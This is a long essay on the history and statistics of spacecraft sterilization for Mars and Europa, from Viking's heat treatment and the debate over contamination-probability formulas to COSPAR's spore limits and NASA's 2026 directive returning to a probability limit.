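Viking's engineers sterilized the landers with dry heat. At a given temperature, equal periods of heating kill equal fractions of the surviving microbes, so the number left after time t is N = N0 × 10^(−t/D), where N0 is the starting number. Each period of length D kills 90% of the microbes still alive, which is a one-log reduction.

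D depends on where the microbes are. In tests that Schalkowsky and colleagues summarized in 1969, it was about 0.3 hours on open surfaces and as much as 5 hours for spores embedded in spacecraft materials. It ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 hours between surfaces pressed together, depending largely on moisture. A four-log reduction would therefore take a little over an hour on an open surface and as much as 20 hours for embedded spores.

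The National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars* give the figures for Viking. Technicians took thousands of samples during assembly and found fewer than 300 spores per square metre on average, and fewer than 300,000 on each lander's exposed surfaces, including the interior surfaces open to the outside. They then sealed the lander in a protective shell and heated it so that every part stayed at 111.7 °C or above for at least 30 hours. NASA credited this with a four-log reduction:

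300,000 × 10^(−4) = 30 spores

A reduction of four orders of magnitude in 30 hours corresponds to a D-value, the time needed for a tenfold reduction, of 7.5 hours. Much of the lander was hotter for longer, so the reduction there was probably greater.

The heating had to last long enough to sterilize the coldest component. A Mars lander is heavily insulated against the Martian night, so its interior warmed more slowly than the parts near the outside. Wolfson recounts that Viking's engineers blew hot nitrogen into the interior and used the cooling pipes of the lander's nuclear power source as a heater. They fixed about 500 temperature sensors to a test model so that a few readings on the real lander would be enough. They had also baked components individually earlier to reduce the microbes buried inside them, which shortened the final treatment. There was very little room for error because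 the hardware teams wanted no extra heat and the quarantine staff wanted no shortfall.

NASA inferred the reduction to 30 survivors from the known heat resistance of *Bacillus subtilis*, its indicator species, rather than by counting. This is a fairly modest inference for a result of 30, since laboratories can heat a large population and count a few dozen survivors. The inference becomes more difficult when the formula predicts fewer than one survivor.

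| Heating time | Expected survivors from 300,000 spores |
|---|---|
| D | 30,000 |
| 4 × D | 30 |
| 5.5 × D | about 1 |
| 8 × D | 0.003 |

Schalkowsky and colleagues explained a fractional number of organisms as an average over repeated trials. A mean of 0.01, for example, implies one organism in total across 100 counts. The figure of 0.003 spores per lander thus means that about three landers in a thousand would carry a survivor.

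The calculation assumes that the kill curve stays straight below the level at which survivors can be measured. This assumption fails if a few of the spores are much tougher than the rest. If 300 of the 300,000 needed ten times as long to die, about 30 ordinary spores and 119 tough ones would be left after 4 × D, five times the number predicted. After 8 × D, the formula predicts 0.003 survivors, but about 48 would be expected. The example is invented, but Wolfson reports that tests on naturally occurring microbes from spacecraft found a small number of very heat-resistant ones, which the engineers called "hardy organisms". Viking's planners allowed for them, although not all of the formal documents mentioned them.

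Viking's life-detection experiment had a separate limit that, unlike the planetary limit, depended on extrapolating that far. The scientists in charge of the experiment required the chance of contaminating it to stay below one in a million. They set the growth probability at 1, assuming that any microbe inside the instrument would grow. If the instrument had started with 100 spores, it would have needed an eight-log reduction. Before the whole lander went into the oven, the team baked the instrument at a higher temperature than quarantine required.

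This second limit alone could have justified sterilizing the lander. NASA once discussed lowering the growth probability for Mars to one in a billion, though it never adopted that value. The project's studies showed that planetary quarantine would then no longer require heating the lander, but the managers decided they would heat it anyway to protect the experiment. Viking is therefore weak evidence that engineers need a contamination limit for the planet to build a sterile lander. They also had a strong scientific reason to build one, because a stray spore in the instrument could have been mistaken for Martian life.

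### Many microbes and one unknown planet

Harrison and North criticized the structure of the Sagan–Coleman formula at a NASA sterilization seminar in January 1973. They did not dispute the numbers that NASA put into the formula.

In their notation the formula is m × Pg, where m is the average number of live organisms released on Mars and Pg is the probability of growth. They reconstructed the reasoning behind it, since Sagan and Coleman had given none. If the organisms' fates are independent and Pg is small, the risk rises in proportion to the number released, so only the average number matters.

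Because the formula treats microbes as independent, it gives the thousandth microbe to land on Mars the same chance of surviving as the first, even if the previous 999 have died. But scientists are uncertain about each microbe mainly because they are uncertain about Mars, and they would learn a good deal about the planet from 999 deaths.

Harrison and North illustrated this with a thumbtack dropped on a flat floor, where it can land "heads" or "tails". Three people all put the chance of heads on one toss at one-half but disagree about the chance of ten heads in a row.

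- One has tossed this tack for months and knows that it behaves like a fair coin. The chance is 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in a thousand.
- Another knows that the tack always lands the same way, but not which way. The chance of ten heads is one-half, the same as for one.
- The last has no idea how the tack behaves and considers every long-run fraction of heads equally likely. The chance works out at 1/11, or about 9 percent.

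Their answers for a single toss don't reveal how they differ. Likewise, an expert who gives only Pg leaves out information needed to calculate the risk from many microbes.

For Mars, Harrison and North drew three curves, all starting from a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single organism will grow. The table gives values for each curve. The middle column comes from a simple model that matches their intermediate curve at both ends. The model assumes a 1 percent chance that Mars can support Earth life at all and, if it can, a 1 percent chance that each microbe will grow.

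| Live organisms released | Independent fates | Intermediate case | Fully dependent fates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | about 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |

With 1,000 organisms, the probability of contamination ranges from about one in ten to one in ten thousand. In the intermediate case it can never exceed one in a hundred, because that is the chance that Mars is habitable for them. Harrison and North thought the real state of knowledge lay between the two extremes.

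The dependence also affects how much sterilization reduces the risk. If all 300,000 of Viking's surface spores would escape onto Mars without heating, and only 30 after it, heating would cut the risk from near certainty to 0.3 percent when the spores' fates are independent. In the intermediate model, it would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.26 percent. With fully dependent fates, heating would not reduce the risk at all, because either every microbe thrives or none does, whether there are 30 or 300,000.

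As with repeated missions, this kind of dependence makes the formula overestimate the risk, so NASA could defend it as cautious. But Harrison and North identified another dependence that can make the formula underestimate the risk. The landings that release the most microbes may also be the ones that put them where they are most likely to grow. Suppose an expert learns that a lander has released 1,000 organisms instead of ten. The expert might infer that it crashed, and a crash makes it more likely that the lander missed its target near the equator. It could have come down near a pole, where most scientists thought liquid water was most likely.

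A made-up case shows how large this effect could be. In it, 99 landings in 100 are soft and release one organism each, with a one-in-a-million chance of growth. The other is a polar crash that releases 1,000 organisms, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The average release is 11 and the growth probability, averaged over landings, is about two in a million, so the formula gives a risk of about 2 in 100,000, which would comfortably meet Viking's limit. The actual risk is nearly one in a thousand, almost all of it from the crash.

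Harrison and North proposed to model the landing first. Analysts would list a few outcomes, such as a soft landing near the equator or a hard one near a pole, and give each a probability. For each outcome, they would estimate how many organisms might escape, using the whole range of possible numbers instead of only the average. They would then estimate how the chance of contamination rises with the number of organisms that escape. Experts would have more work to do, but each question would be easier to answer.

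### An estimate for each way of escaping

North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, applied a version of this approach to Viking. They estimated the chance of contamination at 6 in a million for each lander, about a sixteenth of the mission limit. They counted only microbes that could live without oxygen and reproduce at or below 0 °C, and they gave a separate growth probability for each way a microbe might leave the lander.

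| How the organism leaves the lander | Expected number released | Chance that each one grows | Expected number that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed into the soil | 0.045 | 28 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| Worn free in a dust storm | 14.9 | 0.28 in a million | 4.2 in a million |
| Shaken off a surface | 0.11 | 5.3 in a million | 0.6 in a million |

The sun's ultraviolet light kills an exposed microbe on Mars within minutes, so a microbe buried in the soil is a hundred times as likely to survive as one blown about in a dust storm. Dust storms still account for about 70 percent of the total risk. In the model, around 20,000 live organisms remain sealed inside the lander's materials after sterilization, and erosion would free some of them over the years. The figure of 30 surviving spores covers only the lander's surfaces, so it excludes these organisms.

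If a single growth probability had been applied to all 15 released organisms, Viking's compliance would have depended on the value chosen. The Board's 1970 value of one in ten thousand gives a risk of 1.5 in a thousand, fifteen times the mission limit. A value of one in a million gives a risk of 1.5 in 100,000, which is within the limit. NASA's own advisers and analysts had used both values.

North and colleagues also estimated how far new information might move their result. They gave even odds that it would fall below one in a million, and a chance of a few percent that it would rise above the limit of one in ten thousand. If their estimate of 6 in a million is the average of the results they might reach later, the chance of a result above one in ten thousand can be at most 6 percent. A chance of a few percent therefore means that much of the estimated risk comes from the unlikely possibility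 that Mars is far more hospitable than expected.

Unlike the 1973 proposal, the 1974 model left out differences between landing sites and added up expected numbers of growing organisms, as the old formula did. For a total this small, the sum is a safe upper bound on the probability that any organism grows, even if the microbes do not survive and grow independently. The model's main advantage was that scientists could see which assumptions most affected the result. These were whether usable water existed, whether microbes could survive the journey to it, and whether they would find nutrients there. Laboratories could test some of these assumptions, for example by checking whether spores that had survived the oven could reproduce under Martian conditions if they had water and shade, but little such work had been done.

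### A probability or an agreed index

However the model is structured, its inputs come from people's judgment, and Harrison and North doubted that anyone could judge very small probabilities directly. If an expert puts one event at one in ten thousand and another at one in a million, the expert surely thinks both are unlikely and the second is less likely, but it is much harder to know whether the numbers mean anything more. A royal flush in five-card poker has a probability of about 1.5 in a million, so an expert who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance should prefer to bet on the royal flush, but might well choose differently if offered the bet.

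They argued that probabilities below about one in a hundred are hard to judge because people have few familiar events to compare them with. They recommended breaking a rare event into steps, each likely enough to think about, and asking experts for the probability of each step given the ones before it. This also shows where experts disagree. Two scientists whose estimates of the probability of growth differ by a factor of a thousand may find that they disagree only about whether there is water near the equator.

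Harrison and North end the paper by asking what COSPAR had actually limited. If the formula m × Pg defines the quantity, they wrote, it is not a probability in any sense they understood, because it assumes an independence that no informed scientist believes in. COSPAR's members might have meant only that this calculated quantity should stay below an agreed value. In that case NASA's procedures were appropriate, but the quantity was just one of many possible indices of the threat and was important only because of the international agreement.

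An index can still be useful because two agencies that apply the same formula with the same inputs can check each other's work, and a cleaner spacecraft always gets a better score. But it can't show whether a mission's scientific value justifies its risk, since that comparison needs an actual probability to multiply by the size of the loss. An index is also easy to loosen without changing the official limit. When the Space Science Board lowers Pg, the estimated probability of growth, by a factor of 100, a lander may release 100 times as many microbes under the same one-in-ten-thousand limit.

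### Weighing contamination against lost missions

Harrison and North wanted real probabilities for use in decision analysis, which compares options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Under this approach, sterilization should increase until the expense, delay and equipment damage from a little more would equal the expected harm to Mars that it would prevent. Nobody fixes an acceptable probability of contamination in advance.

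Steg and Cornell had tried a small version of this in 1969, when they found that the standard might be too strict if meeting it delayed the programme. They also calculated how harmful contamination would have to be to justify a delay. Suppose that the data from all 30 planned missions are worth 100 units, that every mission is equally valuable, and that postponing the programme by one mission would cut the chance of a live organism aboard each lander from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The delay is then justified only if the harm from contaminating Mars would exceed about 956 units, nearly ten times the value of all the data.

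That answer depends heavily on the value of the first mission, which a delay sacrifices in the model. If early missions are the most valuable, the first is worth 25 units and the break-even cost of contamination rises to about 7,500. If late missions are the most valuable, the first is worth only 0.2 units and the break-even cost falls to about 9. All three assumptions are defensible, but the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 800. Decision analysis has an advantage over a limit with no stated costs because it makes such judgments visible, but here it didn't narrow them down.

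Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, also favoured decision theory. They started from a study that used a decision tree to compare four possible landers, from a simple atmospheric probe to one that could look for life. The tree had about 60 points of decision or chance. A fuller version had about 3,000 but still left out quarantine. To include it, analysts would have to put a value on Mars itself, and not only for science. For example, people might one day want to make the planet habitable with specially bred plants, and stray microbes could harm those plants even if the microbes had survived only as spores until then.

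Levinthal and colleagues called this a formidable task and doubted that anyone could finish it in time for a mission in 1973. Until it was done, they concluded, agencies should send only flybys, orbiters and heat-sterilized landers, under standards at least as strict as COSPAR's. They defended the standard partly on practical grounds. Mariner 4 had shown that a spacecraft could keep its chance of an accidental impact below 3 in 100,000 and still do useful science. Engineers could calculate the effect of heat within a fairly narrow range, and because heating came last, it also made up for mistakes earlier in assembly.

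They also argued that because contamination harms every country's research, whichever country caused it, the method should be independent of the interests of the nations flying the missions. This is probably the best reason for a fixed limit. An agency doing its own cost-benefit analysis would bear the whole cost of a delayed launch but only part of the loss if Mars became contaminated, and it could justify almost any level of cleanliness by its choice of values. A fixed limit is harder to manipulate this way. Like the burden-of-proof argument of 1967, this supports having a common limit but doesn't determine what the number should be.

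### Growth estimates after Viking

The Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and found conditions that looked unfavourable to microbes. Barengoltz and colleagues report that instruments able to detect about one part in a billion of organic matter found none in the soil. Two of the three life-detection experiments gave positive signals, but most scientists came to attribute these to a strongly oxidizing chemical in the soil. There was ice and a trace of water vapour, but no liquid water.

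A Space Science Board committee revised the growth probabilities in 1978. The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* lists the revised values by region. The last column shows Viking's mission limit of one in ten thousand divided by each growth probability.

| Estimate | Probability of growth | Average release that Viking's limit would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Space Science Board, 1970 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 organism |
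| 1978, polar ice caps | below 1 in 10 million | at least 1,000 |
| 1978, elsewhere, deeper than 6 cm | below 1 in 100 million | at least 10,000 |
| 1978, elsewhere, top 6 cm | below 1 in 10 billion | at least 1 million |

In eight years the estimate for most of the surface had fallen by a factor of at least a million. The limit now allowed a lander there to release more than three times as many organisms as the number of spores technicians had counted on Viking before heating it. Under the formula, landers no longer needed heat sterilization at such sites. Barengoltz and colleagues similarly concluded in 1981 that clean assembly would be enough for the top few centimetres, but that deeper soil and the polar caps still required active measures such as heating.

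The committee objected to its own numbers because it considered it inappropriate to assign a probability to something "qualitatively unknown", and it wanted NASA to base its requirements on experiments. It nevertheless proposed a growth probability below one in 100 trillion for the outer planets. Barengoltz and colleagues explain that it did so only to satisfy NASA's commitment to a mathematical demonstration. With that value, a spacecraft carrying a hundred times the usual number of microbes would still have passed. The number was plainly the index that Harrison and North had suspected, since the scientists had already decided that there was nothing to worry about and supplied a value small enough to give that answer.

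Later reviewers thought the probability of growth on Mars was probably even lower. In 1992, a National Research Council task group called it too small to matter and gave an example of what the formula now allowed. The group multiplied the 1978 value for the surface by rough chances of surviving the flight and leaving the lander, which gave each microbe aboard about a one in 100 trillion chance of contaminating Mars. A spacecraft could then carry 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 on every square centimetre of a 100-square-metre surface, and still meet the original programme limit of one in a thousand.

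The task group gave this as a reason to abandon the calculation. It still recommended at least Viking's level of sterilization for any lander that looked for living organisms, because new instruments could detect a single cell, and a dead cell from Earth could cause a false detection as easily as a live one.

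## Spore counts for Mars landers and the return to a probability limit

By 1980, scientists no longer wanted to estimate the probability of growth, which the formula for contamination risk required. *Developing a probabilistic approach to planetary protection* (Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues, 2025) traces the switch to spore counts back to the conclusion after Viking that Mars was less hospitable than scientists had first believed.

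NASA has graded its requirements since 1982, from clean-room assembly to partial sterilization (Blatt, 2021, *Report Identifies New Approach for Some NASA Missions to Prevent Contaminating Mars*). According to a timeline by Benardini and colleagues, COSPAR's change followed in 1984, when NASA brought it a system of mission categories and a simpler rule based on spores.

A mission's category depends on where it goes and what it does there. In the 2026 policy, Category I covers worlds of no direct interest to research on the origin of life. Category II covers worlds that are of interest to that research but where contamination is only a remote possibility, and it requires little more than documents. Mars orbiters and flybys belong to Category III and Mars landers to Category IV. Category V adds rules for anything that comes back to Earth. With these categories, a project could look up its requirements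 without first finding out its share of a programme limit.

The policy still required a judgment about whether Earth life could grow on Mars, but that judgment now took the form of classifying regions of the planet. In 2002, COSPAR added "special regions" to the policy, which are places where Earth microbes might multiply. It now defines them as places where the temperature is at least −28 °C and the water activity is at least 0.5 at the same time. Water activity measures how available water is to an organism, and pure water has a value of 1. Planners in effect set the probability of growth at 1 inside a special region and treat it as negligible elsewhere.

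This boundary includes a safety margin, which grew from 5 °C in 2006 to 10 °C by 2015. According to a table by Doran and Olson-Francis, the coldest known replication in 2006 was at −15 °C, and experts set the limit at −20 °C. By 2015 the coldest known replication was at −18 °C and the limit was −28 °C. The National Research Council's 2006 study went further and treated all of Mars as special.

### Viking's cleanliness as the standard

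The spore limits for Mars landers are based on the cleanliness of the Viking landers. The 1992 task group recommended that landers carrying life-detection experiments be as clean as Viking was after heat sterilization, and that all other landers be as clean as Viking was before it. COSPAR's current limits follow the same division.

| Limit | Landers that must meet it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 300 spores per square metre, on average | All Mars landers | Viking's average before heating, which was below 300 |
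| 300,000 spores on surfaces | All Mars landers | Viking's surface total before heating, which was below 300,000 |
| 500,000 spores in total, including those in joints and inside materials | All Mars landers | The surface limit plus 200,000, with no matching Viking count |
| 30 spores on surfaces | Landers that look for living organisms or enter a special region | Viking's surface limit after a four-log reduction |

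A life-detection mission can apply the 30-spore limit to the whole lander, or only to the parts that collect, move and analyse samples. If the limit applies only to those parts, the mission must also keep them from picking up microbes from the rest of the spacecraft. A rover that drives into a special region has the same choice, but a spacecraft that lands in one must meet the limit as a whole.

These numbers are based on what the Viking project achieved in the 1970s, not on how many spores Mars could safely receive. If Viking's technicians had achieved 100 spores per square metre, the limit today might well be 100.

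The density and surface limits coincide for a lander with 1,000 square metres of surface. A smaller lander reaches the density limit first. A larger one has to be cleaner than 300 per square metre to stay within the total:

- 1,500 square metres allows an average of 200 spores per square metre
- 10,000 square metres allows 30

An ordinary clean room is not enough to meet either limit. The National Research Council gave about 1,000 spores per square metre as typical for spacecraft assembled in the class of clean room Viking used, so technicians have to clean the hardware repeatedly as they build it. An engineer on the Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, told SpaceNews that the 300,000 spores allowed would fit on the head of a large pin.

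### Counting spores on a spacecraft

Technicians rub a sterile swab or cloth over a measured area and shake the microbes loose into a liquid. They heat the liquid at 80 °C for 15 minutes, put it on a nutrient jelly called tryptic soy agar, keep the plates at 32 °C for 72 hours and count the colonies. COSPAR defines a spore for this purpose as a microbe that survives these steps and grows, so the count excludes true spores that do not germinate within the 72 hours.

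To get from colonies to a spacecraft total, engineers divide the count by the area sampled and by the fraction of the liquid that went onto plates, then multiply by the total area. Suppose the swabs cover a quarter of a square metre, half the liquid goes onto plates and 20 colonies grow. The estimated density is

20 ÷ (0.25 × 0.5) = 160 spores per square metre

A density of 160 spores per square metre gives 160,000 spores on 1,000 square metres. Allowing only for sampling error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true density is about 100 to 250 per square metre, which is within the limit. However, if the swabs pick up only half the spores on a surface, the true density is 320 and the lander exceeds the limit. The calculation also assumes that the swabbed patches resemble the rest of the spacecraft. A few dirty spots could hold most of the spores, and a small sample could easily miss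 them.

Swabs cannot reach spores inside a glued joint or a block of plastic. Engineers estimate those from the type and amount of material, so the total they compare with the 500,000-spore limit is partly an estimate rather than a count.

The planetary protection team for Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed in 2012, reported in *Astrobiology* in 2014 that the spacecraft carried about 278,000 spores at launch, a little over half the total allowed. About 56,400 of them were on the exposed surfaces of the hardware that landed, less than a fifth of the surface limit. The remaining spores were presumably inside materials and joints, or on parts that would not land intact.

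The test misses most microbes. Few of them grow in a laboratory, and most species don't form spores, so the heating step kills them. The plates then favour microbes that grow at moderate temperatures, breathe oxygen and feed on organic matter, whereas Mars is cold and has almost no oxygen and few known sources of food. The 1974 estimate for Viking counted only microbes suited to Martian conditions. Some spore-forming bacteria fit that description, but a test at 32 °C in air isn't designed to find them.

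Counting spores made more sense on Viking, where the main question was how many microbes would survive the oven. Most later landers were never baked whole. For them, the spore count is an indicator of general cleanliness, like a kitchen inspector's test for one common bacterium.

NASA is working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a DNA-based method to supplement or replace the spore test (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026, *Office of Planetary Protection Update*). Sequencing would reveal species that never grow on a plate, but DNA from live cells would have to be distinguished from DNA left by dead ones. A new test would also need a new limit, because the figure of 300,000 refers to colonies counted by the old method. If a new method detected a hundred times as many microbes on the same hardware, a lander as clean as Viking would appear to be far over the limit.

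### What a spore count implies about contamination

A mission team can check a lander against a spore limit before launch. If the count is too high, the team can clean the hardware and test it again. An outside laboratory can also repeat the measurement. No one can check a probability of contamination this way, because it depends on events that may happen on Mars decades later.

A spore limit is measurable but only loosely connected to contamination. According to a note in COSPAR's policy, the spore values came from a probability-based approach meant to ascertain "a probability of 1 x 10-4 of suitable growth conditions at Mars". This is an odd probability to limit, because cleaning a spacecraft cannot change whether Mars has suitable conditions. On a literal reading, Mars has a one in ten thousand chance of being habitable, so the risk of contamination can't exceed that for any number of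 spores, as in Harrison and North's case of fully dependent fates. COSPAR more likely meant that the limits keep the chance of contamination near one in ten thousand, given some assumed chance of growth, but the note doesn't include that assumption.

The 1992 task group's figure of one in 100 trillion for each microbe aboard provides a way to check. If each of 500,000 spores stands for 100 microbes, the lander carries 50 million, and the total risk is

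50,000,000 × 10^(−14) = 5 × 10^(−7)

or one in two million. On these values the spore limit is 200 times stricter than a mission limit of one in ten thousand. But the result depends almost entirely on the 1978 estimate of growth, one in ten billion. With the Space Science Board's 1970 value of one in ten thousand, the same lander would be expected to deliver half a contaminating microbe, and the chance of contamination would be about 40 percent. The same spore count is compatible with either answer.

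A spore count also measures only cleanliness. Two equally clean landers get the same count even if one is heading for a dry plain and the other for a site just outside a special region. A reliable landing system doesn't lower the count, and neither does hardware that keeps its microbes sealed in. A probability calculation can include all these factors, so projects could use it to choose the measures that reduce risk most. But a project can also comply by changing an assumption in the calculation.

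### The reversal of September 2026

In a directive that Cowing published on 29 September 2026, Isaacman told NASA to move away from "procedure-heavy, prescriptive bioburden rules" and towards models of how microbes escape, travel and survive. He also set an immediate baseline probability limit of one in ten thousand per mission while the agency reviews its rules for every world it explores. Missions actively searching for evidence of life keep their existing requirements. The planetary protection officer was to deliver recommendations by December 2026.

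NASA's 2022 standard already allowed ordinary Mars landers to use this calculation instead of the spore limit. The directive makes the calculation the default and requires a justification for using the spore limit.

Isaacman's stated objective is to "further reduce this threshold" as far as science, reliability data and NASA's goals support. Literally, this means a smaller permitted probability, such as one in 100,000, which would make the rule stricter. But the rest of the directive is about exploring faster under fewer procedures, so "reduce" could also mean easing the requirement. The word "further" fits the second reading slightly better, since returning to a probability limit already relaxes the requirement for many missions.

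Even the stricter reading could allow dirtier spacecraft. With the 1992 task group's one-in-100-trillion chance per microbe, a limit of one in 100,000 would permit a billion microbes. That is about 20 times as many as the spore limit permits if each spore represents a hundred microbes. The values that NASA accepts for release, survival and growth will probably matter more than the threshold.

The directive also places NASA "at the close of the original 50-year" period of biological exploration. COSPAR's original period was 20 years, and the present 50-year period restarts with every launch. It ended in 2025 for Viking, but for the Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, it runs until 2070. The end date matters because there would be no reason for a limit after it. NASA already considers the period over for the Moon and, as Benardini and colleagues explain, does not require lunar missions to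 report their biological cleanliness.

COSPAR's panel endorsed its own change on the day the directive appeared, after a year of consultation. According to Cowing, a Mars mission could either meet the spore limits or use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the probabilities of the event sequences leading to contamination. A mission using the assessment would have to show that the probability of a contamination event is at most one in ten thousand over the 50-year period.

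Both changes use the same number, but COSPAR would keep the spore limits as an equal alternative. That would help a small team that can clean and swab a lander but can't afford to model Martian dust. COSPAR also specifies the period the probability covers, which the directive does not. A probability limit is incomplete without a period, because a buried microbe has more chances to escape in 500 years than in 50.

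NASA has asked a team of outside experts, M-FORCE, to review the models behind the Mars rules, test whether the cleaning practices inherited from Viking work, and propose new ranges for the probabilities of release, survival and growth. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the call for members. The review covers orbiters and ordinary landers but excludes life-detection and special-region missions. NASA gave the team three months, from September to November 2026.

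*M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members of the team, including an atmospheric scientist, microbiologists and a professor of law. In late October NASA expected the team to give its findings to the administrator within weeks and to publish them once approved. That timetable is very short for quantities on which estimates once differed by ten orders of magnitude. The order of events is also awkward, because Isaacman set the baseline before the team had reported.

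By early December 2026, NASA had released neither those findings nor the recommendations due that month. COSPAR had not announced whether its Bureau had approved the panel's proposal, which cannot become policy without that approval. In the autumn of 2025, the Bureau took only a month to approve the panel's previous revision, which covered icy worlds. The published spore limits remain COSPAR's rule for Mars landers.

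### Large spacecraft, crews and cost

The best argument for change concerns spacecraft that the spore limits were not designed for. Benardini and colleagues consider the present rules insufficient for robotic craft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, for crewed missions and for equipment that makes fuel or other supplies from Martian materials. The limits are harder to meet on large robotic craft, but engineers could still aim for 200 spores per square metre. A crewed mission cannot meet them, because a human body carries tens of trillions of bacteria and cannot be sterilised with heat. COSPAR concedes in its policy that a crew cannot do everything on the Martian surface inside closed systems.

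The National Academies' committee on planetary protection accepted that human missions need different rules. *CoPP Meeting December 2025* describes a "paradigm shift" towards performance-based rules, which specify the result a mission must achieve but not the method. COSPAR's policy also allows different methods for human missions, but rejects any relaxation of planetary protection goals. A probability limit seems to fit both positions, because it keeps a numerical goal while dropping the spore count. Whether it keeps the same level of protection depends on how honestly analysts model a leaking habitat.

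Supporters of looser rules can also point to better knowledge of Mars. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) concluded that Earth organisms could not multiply in the top metre or so of ground where there is no evidence of ice. It added that cold, dryness and radiation may be deadlier together than each is alone. The committee identified sites where a lander could safely carry more microbes. COSPAR could relax the rules in this way without using a probability, by setting a higher spore limit for dry sites far from ice.

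For ordinary robotic missions, the case from cost is weak. Cowing (2026), in *Testing The Hypothesis, 'Planetary Protection Is Expensive' From The ESA Perspective*, summarizes a review of ESA's missions since 1985:

| Type of mission | Cost of preventing forward contamination |
|---|---|
| Worlds of little concern | Nothing extra |
| Orbiters of Mars and icy worlds | Less than 1 percent of mission cost |
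| Mars landers | Up to about 5 percent of mission cost |

The estimates include staff, investment, design and operating measures, and consumables, according to *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan. The figure for landers rests on very few spacecraft, chiefly the Rosalind Franklin rover, and an agency may be lenient when it assesses its own planetary protection office. A budget share also leaves out the science lost when a project avoids an interesting site because it can't afford to sterilize its lander. Still, 5 percent is modest for a mission whose main purpose may be to look for traces of life, and Isaacman's directive contains no competing figure. Cost has little bearing on crewed missions, because no amount of spending would make a crew sterile.

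The objection to switching now is that the models are not ready. Olsson-Francis and colleagues favour a probabilistic approach for complex missions, but they say that a reliable one requires more knowledge of which organisms live in clean rooms, how spaceflight kills them and where the mathematics fails. Their project has begun with the first term in the formula, the number of microbes aboard at launch. In June 2026, participants at a National Academies meeting were still ranking the knowledge gaps about microbial growth on Mars and discussing what research a risk model might require, according to Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)* (2026).

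New results could also raise or lower the estimates. Doran and Olson-Francis report a 2026 experiment in which microbes in imitation Martian soil accumulated DNA at a water activity of 0.34, well below COSPAR's limit of 0.5. More DNA is consistent with replication but doesn't prove it. The experimenters noted that enough warmth and enough water never occur together on Mars today. If other laboratories confirm the result, COSPAR's limit will no longer be conservative.

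Isaacman's exemption for life-detection missions addresses only part of the concern about science. It keeps such a mission from detecting its own microbes, but the mission could still find bacteria that a less thoroughly cleaned lander had left nearby ten years earlier. COSPAR's panel has meanwhile discussed dropping the special category for life detection. Viking's biologists set their own limit for their instrument, so researchers would probably keep their equipment clean without a rule, but they could not keep other missions' equipment clean.

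### A tank of bacteria that meets the limit

A proposal from Pioneer Labs, a Californian laboratory that engineers microbes for use on Mars, shows what a probability limit might permit. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately sending bacteria to make materials and process waste. Una Nattermann, the laboratory's co-founder and a lead scientist on the proposal, is also a member of M-FORCE. She brings relevant expertise, but her laboratory has an interest in the team's conclusions.

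The spore limit is poorly suited to such a mission because neither of the two strains forms spores. After the heating step, a thousand-litre tank of the living bacteria would probably add almost nothing to the standard count, and could add less than a dusty circuit board.

Pedersen and colleagues instead measured the probability of growth. They starved about 250 billion cells of one strain for 69 days and saw no growth. When nothing happens in N independent trials, the chance of the event per trial is below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence, which here gives roughly one in 80 billion. In a separate test, some 20 trillion cells failed to grow for 56 days in a solution with very little available water, which gives a bound of 1.5 in 10 trillion. Treating the two obstacles as independent, the researchers multiplied the bounds:

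(1.2 × 10^(−11)) × (1.5 × 10^(−13)) = 1.8 × 10^(−24)

A full 1,000-litre tank might hold 10^17 cells. If all of them spilled onto Mars, the calculated risk would be about one in five million, roughly 1/560 of the limit.

These tests improve on asking a committee for its opinion. They distinguish survival from growth, which older estimates often did not do. Starvation alone, for example, left 57 percent of the cells alive. The tests also used more available water than the threshold that defines a special region, which makes them conservative in that respect.

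The multiplication is much harder to defend. Pedersen and colleagues cite studies in which combined stresses were at least as harmful to microbes as the separate effects would predict, and they note that their result could be wrong by a factor of 560 and still meet the limit. But their accident is a burst tank, which would presumably spill nutrients along with the bacteria, so the cells would not be starving, at least at first. Without the starvation factor, the experiments show only that the risk from a smaller spill of 10^12 cells is below about 15 percent, which is 1,500 times the limit.

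## Europa: the contamination calculation of 2000 and its rejection in 2012

Spore limits replaced probability calculations for Mars in the 1980s, but such calculations returned in 2000 for Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Observations suggested that Europa might have an ocean under 10 to 170 km of ice. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, set up a task group to advise on how clean a spacecraft sent there would have to be.

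### Why Europa got the Mars limit

The task group could have extended the category system used for Mars to Europa, but its members disagreed about whether it was suitable. According to the National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa*, most thought too little was known about Europa to use it. They also feared greater harm than on Mars, because an ocean could spread a single surviving microbe's descendants around the moon. A crash might bury debris deep enough in the ice to shield it from radiation, and geological activity might then carry it down to the water.

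Two minorities wanted looser rules. One thought the Mars categories would be enough if tests for radiation-resistant microbes were added. The other argued that no known Earth organism could survive cold, dryness and radiation and then multiply in a salty ocean under enormous pressure. Both groups would have accepted Viking-level cleaning without sterilization, according to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

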